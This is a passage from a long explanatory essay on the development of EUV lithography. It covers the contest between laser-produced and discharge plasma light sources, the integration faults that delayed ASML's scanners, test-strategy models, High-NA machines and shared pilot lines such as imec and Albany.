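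He thinks the cost of each working chip decides these contests. Around 1980 a new optical machine called the stepper exposed 11 wafers an hour, while the established type exposed 40 and cost less than half as much. The stepper still won, because it made a working memory chip for about a fifth of the cost. A newcomer can therefore succeed with a slow machine, but only if its customers can show that most of the chips work.

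xLight, another American start-up, has a final federal award of $150 million for a new kind of EUV light source, according to LaPedus, in *The Latest News In Lithography*. It still needs EUV masks and resists, so it is a variant of EUV and not a rival to it.

Canon has returned with nanoimprint lithography, a contender at SEMATECH's 2004 forum. Canon's machine presses a patterned mould into liquid resist, so it needs neither a projection lens nor an EUV source. The company began selling it in October 2023 and delivered one to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a research centre in Austin, the following year. Canon claims a minimum line width of 14 nanometres, which it says is fine enough for the 5-nanometre generation of processors. No chipmaker appears to have announced volume production of advanced processors with the machine. Because the mould touches the resist, a particle stuck to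 the mould can leave the same defect in every copy until the mould is cleaned or replaced.

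## How did two rival light sources compete for EUV?

When chipmakers voted for EUV as the most likely successor to optical lithography, nobody had a light source bright enough for a factory. Companies were working on laser-produced plasma (LPP) sources, which heat a target with a laser, and discharge-produced plasma (DPP) sources, which heat it with an electric current. ASML used both in its machines before it committed to one. A source costs far less than a complete lithography machine, so this contest comes closer than most in chipmaking to the conditions under which Nelson recommended parallel branches.

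### Two ways to heat tin

Both kinds of light source now heat tin until its atoms lose many of their electrons. The charged atoms then give off light, but the machine's mirrors can use only a narrow band of it around 13.5 nanometres.

In an LPP source, gas pressure pushes molten tin through a nozzle. The jet breaks up, and about a hundred of the fragments merge into each final droplet. *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* (Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) gives a spacing of 1.5 millimetres between droplets and a rate of 50,000 a second, so the stream moves at about 75 metres a second. A carbon-dioxide laser, usually on the floor below, fires at each droplet. The laser's beam is about 100 micrometres wide at its narrowest and the droplet only 30, so a round droplet would catch about 9 percent of the beam. The weak first pulse, or pre-pulse, therefore has to spread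 the tin out.

The pre-pulse raises conversion efficiency, the share of the laser's energy that comes out as usable EUV light. Engineers at Cymer, the American company that developed this source, got about 1 percent without it. With a pre-pulse that turned the droplet into a thin cloud, they reached 6 percent on test equipment.

A bowl-shaped mirror called the collector gathers the light and sends it through a small opening, the intermediate focus, into the rest of the machine. Companies normally measure source power at that opening.

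The later form of DPP is laser-assisted discharge plasma (LDP). *Laser-produced plasma versus laser-assisted discharge plasma* (Schriever, Semprez and colleagues, 2012) describes how it works. Two metal discs rotate in baths of liquid tin, which coats them with a thin film. A pulsed laser evaporates a little tin from one disc, and the vapour forms a cloud between the two discs. A bank of capacitors, connected to the discs through the liquid tin, then discharges through the cloud and heats it to almost 200,000°C. By the next pulse, the discs have turned and carry a fresh film. Thin metal foils catch stray tin before it reaches the collector, which in this design is a set of nested cone-shaped mirrors.

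### The argument about heat

Cymer began with DPP in about 1997. Its design ran a current through xenon gas between fixed electrodes, and the plasma formed so close to them that they absorbed a lot of heat. In Semiconductor Digest's *High-volume manufacturing requirements drive EUV source development* (2005), Cymer's engineers reported that they could remove more than 20 kilowatts of heat from the electrodes. That was close to the limit of known materials and cooling methods, but still too little for a factory source. The electrodes also shed debris, and the plasma was too large to combine light from several sources in one beam.

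The plasma in a laser-produced plasma (LPP) source sits in a near-vacuum, some distance from any solid part. In *Advances in EUV light sources*, a paper from Cymer, Farrar, La Fontaine and colleagues (2012) put the heat loads orders of magnitude below those of discharge-produced plasma (DPP). Cymer was selling LPP sources by then, but it had also spent seven years trying to make a discharge source work.

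Xtreme, the German company that developed LDP, replied that rotating discs spread the heat over a moving surface, which fixed electrodes cannot do. It also argued that the trigger laser never misses its target because the film of tin is continuous, whereas an LPP laser has to hit every droplet. Marc Corthout, Xtreme's president, told IEEE Spectrum that LPP needed about ten times as much electricity to produce the same amount of light.

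Xtreme also claimed to have proved that LDP could exceed 250 watts. Its *Progress on Laser Assisted Discharge Produced Plasma (LDP) EUV Light Source Technology* (2012) bases this on separate experiments. In one, engineers fired two weak pulses less than 10 microseconds apart, equivalent to about 100,000 pulses a second. In another, on a different test stand, they raised the energy of each pulse above what a 250-watt source would need.

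These experiments leave the objection about heat unresolved. Two weak pulses warm a disc far less than a day of strong pulses at 100,000 per second. A convincing test would have needed full pulse energy at the full rate for hours, which requires something close to the finished source.

### From many concepts to two

Schriever and colleagues list several ideas that companies dropped early. Compact discharge designs, including Cymer's, soon reached limits on power and lifetime. Synchrotrons, which the European EUCLIDES programme had considered, were much too large and expensive.

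Cymer switched to LPP in autumn 2004. It first planned to use lithium droplets and an ultraviolet laser, partly because lithium would evaporate off a heated collector. By 2007 it had moved to tin and a carbon-dioxide laser. Its engineers had fired three kinds of laser at solid pieces of xenon, tin and lithium. The best results were 4 to 5 percent for tin with the carbon-dioxide laser and 2 to 2.5 percent for lithium with the ultraviolet laser. They also tried indium and several alloys, but none did better overall than pure tin. Such tests are cheap because they need no droplets or collector, and a team can run them side by side without losing anything because no combination depends on the result for another.

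Xtreme worked on both LPP and discharge sources in its early years. Ushio, a Japanese lamp maker, bought half of the company in 2005 and the rest in 2008, and Xtreme later took over Philips's EUV business, as Evertiq's *Ushio acquires Philips' Extreme UV business* reports. Gigaphoton, a Japanese laser company, chose LPP. Ushio also owned half of Gigaphoton until it sold its share to its partner Komatsu in 2011. For about three years, Ushio had investments in both kinds of source.

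ASML let the source makers compete. The alpha tools it shipped in 2006 used DPP sources, which produced about 10 watts in 2007, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. For the next machine, the pre-production NXE:3100, ASML planned to use mostly Cymer's LPP sources, but it installed an Xtreme source in the one at IMEC. It told IEEE Spectrum that the production model after that would accept either kind. This was possible because each source had its own collector and delivered its light at the same opening.

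### Watts claimed and watts sustained

The power a factory source needed kept rising. Toolmakers wanted a few watts in 1996, 115 by 2005 and at least 180 by 2007, mainly because resists needed more light than they had hoped. By 2012 the requirement was about 250 watts, enough to expose 100 wafers an hour.

The companies' published results are hard to compare because they often measured power in bursts. A source that gives 90 watts but is on for only a fifth of the time averages 18 watts. A source also has to hold some power in reserve to correct for weak pulses, so that each part of the wafer receives almost the same energy. Power measured without this correction, called dose control, is therefore higher than a customer would get.

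Cymer announced at a lithography conference in early 2012 that it had reached 158 watts in the laboratory, according to EE Journal's *EUV Gets Closer to Hitting the Mark*. Farrar and colleagues show that the source was on for about 3 percent of the time in that test, so its average power was about 5 watts. The next table lists headline and sustained results separately.

| Date | Source | Power (watts) | Conditions |
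|---|---|---|---|
| May 2007 | Cymer, LPP | 25 | Bursts |
| April 2010 | Gigaphoton, LPP | 104 | Very short bursts |
| 2011 | Cymer, LPP | Up to 10 | Dose-controlled, at customers' sites |
| October 2011 | Xtreme, LDP | 30 | Continuous |
| Early 2012 | Cymer, LPP | 158 | On about 3 percent of the time |
| October 2012 | Xtreme, LDP | 74 | Bursts |
| Mid-2014 | Cymer, LPP | Over 40 | Dose-controlled, first NXE:3300 machines |
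| Late 2014 | Gigaphoton, LPP | 118 | Ten minutes |
| Winter 2015–16 | Cymer, LPP | 210 | Dose-controlled, one hour |

Even the continuous figures are not fully reliable. IEEE Spectrum credited Xtreme with 34 watts of continuous power in 2010, but Ushio (2011) announced 30 watts as a new achievement. The two figures were probably measured at different points in the light source.

Forecasts of source power were less reliable than measurements. In Laser Focus World's *Laser-produced plasma presents most viable route to EUV lithography* (2007), a Cymer director expected 100 watts by the end of that year. Customers did not get 100 dose-controlled watts until some time after mid-2014. According to Lammers, ASML's plan in late 2010 called for more than 250 watts in 2012 and 350 in 2013. A SEMATECH director told him that sources were then producing 45 watts in the laboratory and 15 in the field.

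### How the discharge branch ended

At the end of 2012, LDP still seemed competitive on sustained power. Xtreme's LDP source had run continuously at 30 watts, while Cymer's sources at customers' sites gave 10 to 20. Xtreme's source at IMEC had worked so badly at first that the company spent the first half of 2012 redesigning it, but its uptime then exceeded 90 percent in some weeks and averaged over 75 percent across 13 weeks. Cymer reported about 70 percent for its own sources. Both companies' sources were still a long way from factory use. Xtreme's had been used to print 3,000 wafers in total, a number that a 2018 production machine could print in a day.

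Cymer had a clearer route to higher power with LPP, through a better pre-pulse and a stronger laser. Short bursts had already shown how much power the two might produce. Xtreme still had to show that its discs could survive ten times as much power.

In October 2012, the same month as Xtreme's presentation, ASML agreed to buy Cymer for about €1.95 billion, and it completed the purchase in May 2013. Xtreme and Gigaphoton then had to sell to a company that owned their competitor. They had no other large customer, because Nikon had stopped developing EUV machines in 2011. Ushio appears to have given up on sources for scanners in 2013. The purchase and the doubts about heat were both reasons to stop, and it is hard to tell which mattered more. ASML chose between the two sources based on what its engineers expected, years before either had reached the target.

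LDP survived in work that needs less light. After 15 years of development, a customer accepted Ushio's LDP source for mask shops, according to van Gerven's *Ushio sells its first EUV light source*. The Dutch research institute TNO still uses a Ushio source in its EBL2 facility, where it exposes masks and other parts to EUV light to see how they age (TNO, 2026).

### The winner still needed six years

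Cymer's source reached 250 watts in 2018, 14 years after the company had chosen LPP and six after ASML had planned to have it. An equation shows where the extra power came from:

power at the intermediate focus = laser power × conversion efficiency × (1 − reserve) × share of light delivered

The reserve is the part held back for dose control. Fomenkov and colleagues give most of these numbers for two of Cymer's designs.

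| | 2011, no pre-pulse | 2013, with pre-pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Laser power on the droplets | 8 kW | 12 kW |
| Conversion efficiency | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Reserve for dose control | 45% | 30% |
| EUV light left after the reserve | 35 W | 210 W |
| Power at the intermediate focus | 10 W | 50 W |

In both designs, only about a quarter of the remaining light reached the opening. Most of the fivefold gain came from better conversion efficiency, which engineers achieved by studying how droplets behaved in one design before building the next.

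In the 2011 design, each droplet acted as one of the laser's mirrors and so triggered its own pulse. This kept the timing simple but prevented the engineers from shaping the pulse. They replaced this design with a small laser whose pulse passes through a chain of amplifiers, which gave 30 watts, and then added the pre-pulse. At 12 kilowatts, heat impaired the lenses that focused the beam, and the amplifiers had reached their maximum power. The next design therefore replaced the lenses with mirrors and added a fourth amplifier. Cymer could hardly have specified those changes without first running the earlier source at high power.

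Some work did go on in parallel within the LPP branch. By 2012 Cymer had built ten complete sources and kept four at its factory, where separate teams worked on power, lifetime and reliability. Its engineers later developed a stronger starting laser and stronger amplifiers at the same time, testing each with the older version of the other. They combined the two in 2015 and ran the combined system at 210 watts within months. Two parts can be developed at the same time in this way when there is a working version of each to test the other with.

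The effect of ASML's purchase of Cymer is harder to judge. The deal put the designers of the source and the scanner under one owner, and gave Cymer a parent whose largest customers had newly committed $6 billion to it. But the source power available to customers rose from 10 watts in 2011 to a little over 40 in 2014 and 250 in 2018, doubling roughly every year and a half both before and after the deal. Each doubling may have been harder than the last, in which case ASML's money kept the pace from slowing.

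Production power has grown much more slowly since. ASML's strongest source in factory use gives 600 watts, according to van Gerven (2026) in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*. The machines that use it expose about 220 wafers an hour. In April 2025 the company demonstrated 1,000 watts in its laboratory by firing at 100,000 droplets a second (ASML, *Our business strategy*). The new method shapes each droplet with two pulses before the main one.

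ASML plans to sell a 1,000-watt machine by about 2030 and expects it to expose more than 330 wafers an hour. Output would rise 50 percent with 67 percent more light, because the machine also spends time moving the wafer between exposures. An ASML spokesperson called the tests a research milestone, not a commercial one, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*. The scanner still has to withstand the stronger light for years and move its masks faster.

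### What the second branch bought

The discharge source (LDP) gave ASML real insurance against a flaw in laser-produced plasma (LPP). Until about 2012, an engineer could reasonably doubt that anyone would ever hit 50,000 droplets a second reliably enough for a factory, and LDP did not have that problem. The two sources failed in different ways, so a fault in one was little evidence of a fault in the other. Gigaphoton also used LPP, so it gave much weaker cover against a flaw in that method, but it did protect ASML against Cymer failing as a company. Gigaphoton reached 118 watts in late 2014, only months after Cymer's first machines were giving just over 40, though it did so in a ten-minute test, which is much easier than what Cymer's machines had to do.

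Having LDP as a backup also cost ASML little, because Ushio and the Japanese government's research agency NEDO paid for much of it. In Nelson's fighter example, one sponsor pays for every prototype and keeps the benefit. Here Ushio took the loss when LDP lost out, while ASML got the benefit. Ushio would probably not fund such work again on the same terms, so other toolmakers can't count on finding a similar partner.

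The DPP branch also supplied light several years before LPP could. Cymer increased its LPP power 25-fold during 2006, from about one watt to 25 watts in bursts. In the meantime, the DPP sources in ASML's alpha tools let researchers work on masks and resists with a complete machine. A dim LPP source might have been enough for some of that work, since ASML says the source in its 2010 machine gave only one watt at first.

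The evidence that competition sped up Cymer's work is weak. Lammers wrote in 2010 that the three companies had stepped up their efforts and upset the assumption that Cymer would dominate. But Cymer's forecasts slipped by years both with and without a strong rival, and the power of its light source grew at least as fast after ASML bought the company. Rivalry may even have made the sources harder to compare, since each company had a reason to publish results from its most flattering burst.

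The DPP branch also did not shorten the longest sequence of work, which was developing the LPP source. Light from DPP let work on masks and resists continue, but factories still had to wait for the LPP source to go through one design after another, and those designs shared almost nothing with Xtreme's discs. Parallel work might have saved more time at the start. Cymer spent seven years on discharge sources before it turned to LPP, and a small LPP team in 1997 could have run into some of the later problems sooner. That would not have saved all seven years, because good droplet generators and powerful enough lasers came later.

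### Light from a particle accelerator

Investors are now funding a third kind of source, the free-electron laser, which needs no tin. An accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light and sends them between rows of magnets with alternating poles. The magnets make the electrons swerve from side to side, which causes them to give off an intense, narrow beam of light. Engineers can choose its wavelength by changing the electrons' energy or the magnets.

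xLight, a start-up chaired by former Intel chief executive Pat Gelsinger, has the best-funded of these projects. Its federal award will pay for a prototype at the Albany NanoTech Complex in New York, according to *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight*. In June 2026 the company was raising another $350 million, according to Dina's *xLight EUV bet* (2026). It aims to have a prototype that can connect to a production environment by 2028.

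Each installation would measure about 100 by 50 metres and stand outside the chip factory (Jacobs, *Ex-Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger is back in chipmaking with an xLight deal*). It would feed many scanners at once, and xLight wants to sell the light as a utility (Liang, 2026, *xLight bets on EUV light source, eyes ASML deal*). Each laser would have a theoretical output of about 5 kilowatts and feed as many as 20 scanners (陳, *英特爾前執行長坐鎮！美AI新創公司想分食艾司摩爾獨佔已久的光刻機蛋糕*). Shared equally, that is 250 watts per scanner, less than half of what ASML's best source already supplies. At 1,000 watts each, one laser could serve only five scanners. A breakdown would also stop every scanner it feeds, so a factory would probably want a spare.

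Gelsinger claimed in late 2025 that the lasers would raise wafer output by 30 to 40 percent. By June 2026, the company was claiming 50 percent in existing factories and a doubling in new ones, although it had no working prototype.

xLight depends on ASML, as Xtreme did. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has confirmed that the two companies are working together on a demonstration, but called it a long journey. Shilov (2026), in *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech*, reports a note from the bank JPMorgan which says that ASML sees no reason to try free-electron lasers, a technology that may be a decade away. Two other start-ups, Substrate and Tau Systems, are also working on light from accelerators.

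By the time any of them has a product, ASML may be selling 1,000-watt sources, and its engineers see a path to 1,500 watts. Van Gerven notes that if power no longer limits the scanner, a new source will have to win on running time, electricity use or cost. xLight can only prove such an advantage by running a laser beside working scanners for months, and nobody has yet connected one to a scanner.

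## Why can't subsystems be perfected separately and then assembled?

A light source can run well for months on its own and still fail once it shares a vacuum, a frame and a control system with a scanner. Integration learning is what engineers can learn only by running all the subsystems together in one machine. If none were needed, a sponsor could pay for every subsystem's test bench at once, and development would take as long as the slowest subsystem plus a short assembly.

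EUV LLC's laboratories tried this approach when they built the Engineering Test Stand, the first complete EUV machine that could scan a full-size field. *System integration and performance of the EUV engineering test stand* (Tichenor, Ray-Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2001) describes how separate teams developed and tested the light source with its mirrors, the projection optics and the moving stages in parallel. The main chamber's vibration dampers needed a load, so engineers tested them with dummy weights in place of the missing parts. The laboratories aimed to start the stand six months earlier than planned, and were printing test images by early 2001.

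After running the Engineering Test Stand for two years, Lee, Chandhok and colleagues (2003) concluded in *Engineering Tests Stand (ETS) Updates* that "EUV has no surprises!" But the stand's light was dim. In its first scans with a stronger laser, the wafer moved at 0.14 millimetres a second, against a design speed of 10. Most of the faults that later delayed EUV depended on bright light, long running or both.

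### Five faults and how long they took to fix

In 2003 the head of one laser company put "no debris" first among the advantages of laser-produced plasma, in Laser Focus World's *Extreme-UV sources are on track for next-generation chip manufacturing*. He was talking about xenon, a gas that does not settle on mirrors. Cymer later switched to tin, which gives more light but settles on them. By 2009 its source had a working system for protecting the collector mirror, but the bursts in its published tests lasted 0.4 seconds, or about 20,000 droplets at today's rate.

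The first collector mirrors in ASML's pre-production machine, the NXE:3100, lasted an average of 7 billion pulses at customers' sites, or 39 hours of continuous light at 50,000 pulses a second. *Next Generation Lithography* (Bendik, Brandt and colleagues, 2011) attributed this to tin particles, tin vapour, and fast ions and atoms that wore away the coating. Engineers added a protective layer to the mirror, and by May 2013 the average had risen to 42 billion pulses (Banine, 2013, *EUV lithography: status, future requirements and challenges*). They had also used a reactive gas to clean tin off a collector while the collector stayed in the source. The first big improvement took about two years, and *EUVL Exposure Tools for HVM* (Fomenkov, 2016) still discussed collector lifetime.

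Tin fouling is the weakest of the five examples, because a source on a test stand would also have shown it if it had run long enough. Mirror heating is harder to find on a bench, because it needs a bright source. If each reflection loses 30 percent of the light, the first mirror in the scanner absorbs about 3 watts from a 10-watt source and about 75 watts from a 250-watt source. The warm mirror changes shape and distorts the image. *EUVL into production* (Stoeldraijer, Ockwell and Wagner, 2009) reported that an EUV interferometer had measured the error of the NXE:3100's optics at no more than 0.7 nanometres, but such a measurement needs little light and leaves the mirrors cool.

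Some heat problems had already appeared on the test stand. Its first laser produced only 40 watts, which kept heat low while the team set up the machine. At higher laser power, the plasma heated the xenon nozzle, which made the already poor light output worse. *Performance upgrades in the EUV Engineering Test Stand* (Tichenor, Replogle and colleagues, 2002) describes a new nozzle with a heat shield, in place about a year after the first images. The team also replaced the platform under the wafer with a glass-ceramic one that barely expands when motors and sensors warm it. No public account appears to report how badly heating distorted the images of the first NXE machines, or how long ASML took to correct it.

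The source and the scanner have to control the light dose together. In September 2009, the output of Cymer's source on its own, running at 50 watts in 0.4-second bursts, varied by ±11 percent without correction and ±0.35 percent with it. ASML still had to connect the source's controls to the scanner's and measure the dose with its own sensors. In 2011, sources at customers' sites gave at most 10 watts with dose control. By November 2013, Banine showed 50 watts for an hour, with more than 99.7 percent of chips within half a percent of the target dose.

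Customers' machines passed 40 watts in mid-2014, nearly five years after the bench result. Cymer also redesigned its laser during those years, so dose control explains only part of the delay. The dose control problem came back as power rose. When ASML had just reached 250 watts in tests, Intel's Turkot (2017) still listed satisfactory dose control at high power as something to be ensured.

In an EUV machine, alignment between layers depends on the mask, its electrostatic clamp and the optics as well as on the stages. Light strikes the mask at about 6 degrees from the vertical, so a mask that sits 100 nanometres too high shifts the pattern sideways by about 10 nanometres. The optics shrink that shift to 2.6 nanometres on the wafer, which is most of the roughly 3 nanometres of error that Patel says chipmakers can allow between layers. Testing the wafer stage alone would not reveal the shift.

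Some alignment errors were easy to correct. After changing the test stand's stages in 2001, the team had to remeasure the angle between the paths of the mask and the wafer. It was 210 microradians, enough to shift the pattern by nearly 7 micrometres over the length of one field. The team corrected it with two rounds of test prints.

*Progress in EUV lithography towards manufacturing from an exposure tool perspective* (2012) examines causes of misalignment peculiar to EUV. Researchers had identified these causes on IMEC's alpha tool and then studied them again on its replacement, the NXE:3100. ASML's specification for the alpha tool allowed errors of up to 7 nanometres. In 2013 ASML's first production model, the NXE:3300B, achieved about 1.3 nanometres between layers printed on the same machine. This improvement took seven years and three generations of machine.

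### Particles on the mask, and the repairs that led to them

The fifth fault came partly from repairs to earlier ones. In 2001 the gas left in the test stand's vacuum was mostly water vapour, which was harmless to the mirrors in the dark but oxidised them under EUV light. The team found that a little ethanol prevented this, but the light could then break down leftover hydrocarbons and deposit carbon on the mirrors. After 20 months of low-power running, the reflectivity of one set of mirrors had fallen from 66 percent to between 48 and 56 percent. The carbon on them was 20 to 30 nanometres thick, and there was no sign of oxide.

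ASML's production machines use hydrogen instead, at about 5 pascals, or one twenty-thousandth of atmospheric pressure. The hydrogen prevents oxidation and removes carbon, but it also carries particles around the machine, as van de Kerkhof, Cloin and colleagues (2019) explain in *Defectivity Improvements Enabling HVM for EUV Scanners*. EUV light also turns some of the hydrogen into a chemically active plasma.

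The plasma that EUV light creates in a scanner can free particles from surfaces, and a 20-nanometre particle on the mask is large enough to matter. *Laser light scattering (LLS) to observe plasma impact on the adhesion of micrometer-sized particles to a surface*, a 2023 paper, reports that plasma can cause particles to land on masks even in a very clean scanner. Engineers can run a mask handler thousands of times on a bench and count the particles that its moving parts shed, but without EUV light there is no plasma, so the test misses the particles that plasma would free.

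ASML worked in parallel on two ways to protect the mask from particles, according to van de Kerkhof, Yakunin and colleagues. One was a pellicle, a thin transparent film that covers the mask but absorbs some of the light. The other was to stop particles from reaching the mask. ASML was still presenting improvements in June 2019, six years after it shipped the first production machine.

### Why faults appear one after another

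A machine with n subsystems has n(n−1)/2 pairs that might disturb each other. ASML divides its newest machine into eight main parts, which make 28 pairs. Sixteen parts would make 120. Most pairs never cause trouble, but nobody knows beforehand which ones will. The particle fault involved the light, the gas, the mirrors and the mask together.

Having many pairs of subsystems causes delay mainly because engineers can't check them all on the first day. One fault often hides another. A weak light source hides mirror heating, and a collector that wears out after 39 hours of light prevents the long runs that would expose slower kinds of damage. The next fault appears only after a repair lets the machine run harder or longer.

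Bench tests can also measure the wrong thing. According to Bendik and colleagues, the industry believed early on that it could check EUV mirrors and masks without using EUV light. By 2011 engineers had found too many effects that depend on the wavelength, and because the industry had changed its mind late, measuring instruments lagged well behind the scanners.

Stefan Thomke and David Bell studied how many tests a product team should run in *Sequential Testing in Product Development* (2001). In the simplest version of their model, the best number is the square root of the avoidable redesign cost divided by the cost of a test. If finding every problem at the end would add $480 million in redesign costs, a team should run 20 bench tests at $1.2 million each, but only two tests of a complete machine at $120 million each. They also found many cheap tests work best when each one catches different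 problems, while a few realistic tests are better when each test is a more realistic version of the one before.

Cheap bench tests are therefore a good way to find faults inside subsystems, but finding faults between subsystems takes a few expensive machines. Using the model of parallel and serial tests described earlier, Christoph Loch, Christian Terwiesch and Thomke also found that parallel testing becomes less attractive when tests are imperfect, and that a modular design makes testing cheaper. For example, a machine might have four modules with three versions of each. If the modules don't affect one another, 12 module tests are enough to find the best version of each. If they do, the team may have to try all 81 combinations.

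### What each machine passed on

The test stand's main lesson for later machines was how to run EUV optics in a vacuum. Chipmakers also used the stand to study flare, the stray light that rough mirrors scatter across the image. By adjusting the mask pattern, they cut the line-width variation caused by flare from 13 nanometres to 1.3.

ASML's plans from 2009, which Stoeldraijer and colleagues presented, show how much it expected from each later generation.

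| Machine | Planned or actual first shipment | Smallest half-pitch (nm) | Alignment error allowed (nm) | Wafers an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha tool | 2006 | 32 | 7 | 5 |
| NXE:3100 | 2010 | 27 | 4.5 | 60 |
| NXE:3300B | 2012 (actually 2013) | 22 | 3.5 | 125 |

The NXE:3100 took its vacuum layout and mask clamp design from the alpha tool and used an improved version of that tool's optics, which let through 30 percent more light. Its alignment and focus sensors were adapted from ASML's ordinary optical machines to work in a vacuum. In the second half of 2009, ASML was testing each section on its own. It left tests of imaging, alignment between layers, reliability and throughput until the first half of 2010 because they needed the complete machine.

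Alpha tools exposed only five wafers an hour, too few for anyone to study how a machine drifts over a long production run. The NXE:3100 was the first EUV machine fast enough to expose wafers in batches, according to Hendrickx, Hermans and colleagues in *EUV lithography in pre-production mode*. But by mid-2013 these machines had exposed only about 46,000 wafers in total, roughly what one 2018 production machine could print in two weeks. To find wear in the moving parts sooner, ASML cycled more than 900,000 wafers through its NXE:3300B machines, presumably exposing few of them.

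### The case of High-NA

ASML's High-NA machine, the EXE, is the best evidence that testing subsystems separately can work. Its numerical aperture is 0.55, up from 0.33, so it can print finer lines. *The High NA EUV exposure tool* (van Schoot, Lok et al., 2023) describes four main modules that engineers can test independently. ASML worked on the wafer module in Veldhoven, the Netherlands, the mask module in Wilton, Connecticut, and the source in San Diego. The German company Zeiss built the optics in Oberkochen.

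By mid-2023, three sources had passed their tests and four wafer modules were in use. The source had fired more than 100 billion pulses, about 14 times the average life of the first NXE:3100 collectors, so a fault like the one those collectors had would have shown up in San Diego. ASML also installed a forerunner of the projection optics in the first machine to test the mechanics and electronics before the finished optics arrived.

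Five of the eight main parts are common to the older EUV machines. Those five form 10 of the 28 possible pairs, so reusing more than 60 percent of the parts meant that only 36 percent of the pairs had already run together. The other 18 pairs each include at least one new part. Some reused parts also faced new conditions. The source sits at a different angle, for example, and the wafer stage has to accelerate about twice as hard.

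High-NA EUV has still been introduced much faster than the first EUV machines were. ASML shipped the first modules to Intel in December 2023 (Middleton, 2024, *5 things you should know about High NA EUV lithography*). It shipped the first production model 19 months later, after installing five research machines at Intel, TSMC, Samsung and a laboratory it shares with IMEC (van Gerven, 2025, *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner*). With the first EUV machines, the step from the NXE:3100 to the NXE:3300B took about three years.

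ASML announced in July 2026 that Intel was using High-NA in high-volume production of some of its processors (*High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product*). That was 31 months after the first High-NA shipment, whereas the first EUV generation took nine years to get from a pre-production machine to consumer products.

Intel's use of High-NA is limited, though. It has qualified both High-NA and the older EUV machines for the same layers, so a breakdown would not stop production. Van Gerven (2026) reports in *ASML's high-NA EUV tech shifts from R&D to production qualification phase* that, in February 2026, chipmakers were still two to three years from moving High-NA into high-volume production. It had already taken about ten years to get from the idea behind the optics to the first image, according to van Schoot and colleagues.

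ASML has published no figure for how much time parallel module testing saved. In a description on SemiWiki, the company says only that modules streamline installation. Much of the gain over the first generation must come from starting with a working source and with masks and resists that chipmakers already used. Researchers also tested resists for High-NA on a small exposure tool at Berkeley before any complete scanner could print. The closest thing to a measurement is the six months that the test stand's builders hoped to save in 2001, and they did not attribute all of it to parallel testing.

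### Would more complete machines find faults sooner?

Suppose a new machine has five faults, and each one stays hidden until engineers have fixed the one before. It then appears at random, after an average of four months of running. Diagnosing it, redesigning the part and refitting the machine takes another eight months. Extra machines shorten only the wait for the fault to appear. In the last column of the table, each machine costs $120 million, the price of ASML's 2010 model.

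| Complete machines running | Months to clear all five faults | Cost of extra machines per month saved ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | |
| 2 | 50 | 12 |
| 4 | 45 | 48 |
| 10 | 42 | 240 |

A second machine looks like good value, but a tenth does not. Each month the second machine saves costs about what the published elasticities suggest for a $1 billion project. If all five faults were visible from the start and engineers could fix them in parallel, one machine would be finished in about 17 months, so most of the delay comes from faults hiding one another. Catching two of the faults on test benches would cut the schedule to 36 months with one machine, which is shorter than the schedule for ten machines with all five faults left in.

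These numbers are invented, and real faults vary. Extra machines help most with rare, random failures, because ten machines build up running hours ten times as fast as one. They can't speed up wear in a single part, but engineers can test a different coating in each machine. Banine's figures cover eight collectors without the protective layer and 19 with it, a comparison that would have taken far longer on one machine.

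In November 2013 ASML had eleven NXE:3300B machines at various stages of assembly and testing. Products still took another six years, some of which went on raising the source power. Nobody can say how long the same work would have taken with two machines.

Finishing one crude machine early may be more useful than building several good ones later. The test stand began with a rough set of projection optics while its builders made a better set, and the alpha tools used dim discharge sources, so engineers could start working on the first faults sooner. But a crude machine still has to be bright enough and run for long enough to expose the faults that matter. The test stand went two years without major surprises, but it was too dim and ran for too little time to meet that standard.

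## Do shared pilot lines limit how many prototypes can be tested?

Engineers need realistic wafers to find a prototype scanner's faults. To measure how well the scanner lines up two layers, they need a wafer that already carries the first one. To test a new resist, they coat a wafer with it, expose and develop it, etch the layer underneath and inspect the result. The etch is part of the test because a pattern that looks sharp in the resist can still break up during etching. Almost every step needs a different machine, and most such tests take place on a pilot line, a small production line with one or a few of each type of machine used in a chip factory.

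Proving that a process is reliable takes many measurements. imec's *Preparing High NA EUV for high-volume manufacturing* gives a target of one defect per million contact holes, the tiny openings that connect one layer to the next. If inspectors check a million holes and find no defects, the true rate could still be two per million, because a process with that rate would produce a million holes without a defect about one time in seven. To be 95 percent confident of meeting the target, inspectors need to check about three million holes and find no defects.

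A new kind of mask can require its own pilot line. High-NA optics print only half the usual area in one exposure, so chipmakers have to build a large chip from two exposures joined at a seam. A mask twice as long would remove the seam, but Tom's Hardware's *Intel surpasses one million High-NA EUV wafers processed* lists equipment that would have to change, including the machines that coat, write, etch, clean and inspect masks, and the scanner itself. ASML and TSMC are aiming for a pilot line for the larger masks by 2031 and production by 2033, according to Asianet Newsable's *INTC Stock Jumps Premarket As Intel Takes Early Lead*.

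### Where outsiders can test

Few places let several companies work on a complete EUV line. The two best known are imec in Leuven, Belgium, and the Albany NanoTech Complex in New York State, which each received one of ASML's first two alpha tools in 2006.

imec has more than 12,000 square metres of cleanroom, by Evertiq (2026)'s count. In June 2024 it opened a High-NA laboratory with ASML in Veldhoven, in the Netherlands, after what ASML (2024) called a build and integration period of years. The laboratory has the first prototype High-NA scanner, along with machines that coat, develop and measure wafers. Chipmakers use it to develop private processes before their own scanners are running, and suppliers use it to develop materials and equipment. imec and its research partners use it to prepare later generations. They do some of the other processing in Leuven, so some of their wafers have to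 cross the border to be exposed.

The non-profit NY Creates runs the Albany complex, which dates from 1997. Its High-NA centre opened on 30 November 2026, after the first wafers went through the scanner. *Albany chip research center opens after its first wafer runs* (2026) reports that the scanner still had to pass qualification, which the governor's office expected within days. The companies involved include IBM, Micron, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron.

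Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California runs a smaller shared facility, where exposure tools print a tiny patch of a pattern with EUV light from a synchrotron. As Bendik and colleagues explained in 2011, resist researchers need a tool two or three chip generations ahead of anything on sale, and nobody can make a business of selling one just for resist work. A synchrotron spreads the cost of the light over many users, so resist research can continue cheaply in parallel while engineers are still struggling with the tin source. But a tiny patch can't show whether a full-size scanner aligns its layers or how many defects it leaves across a wafer.

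### Signs of a shortage

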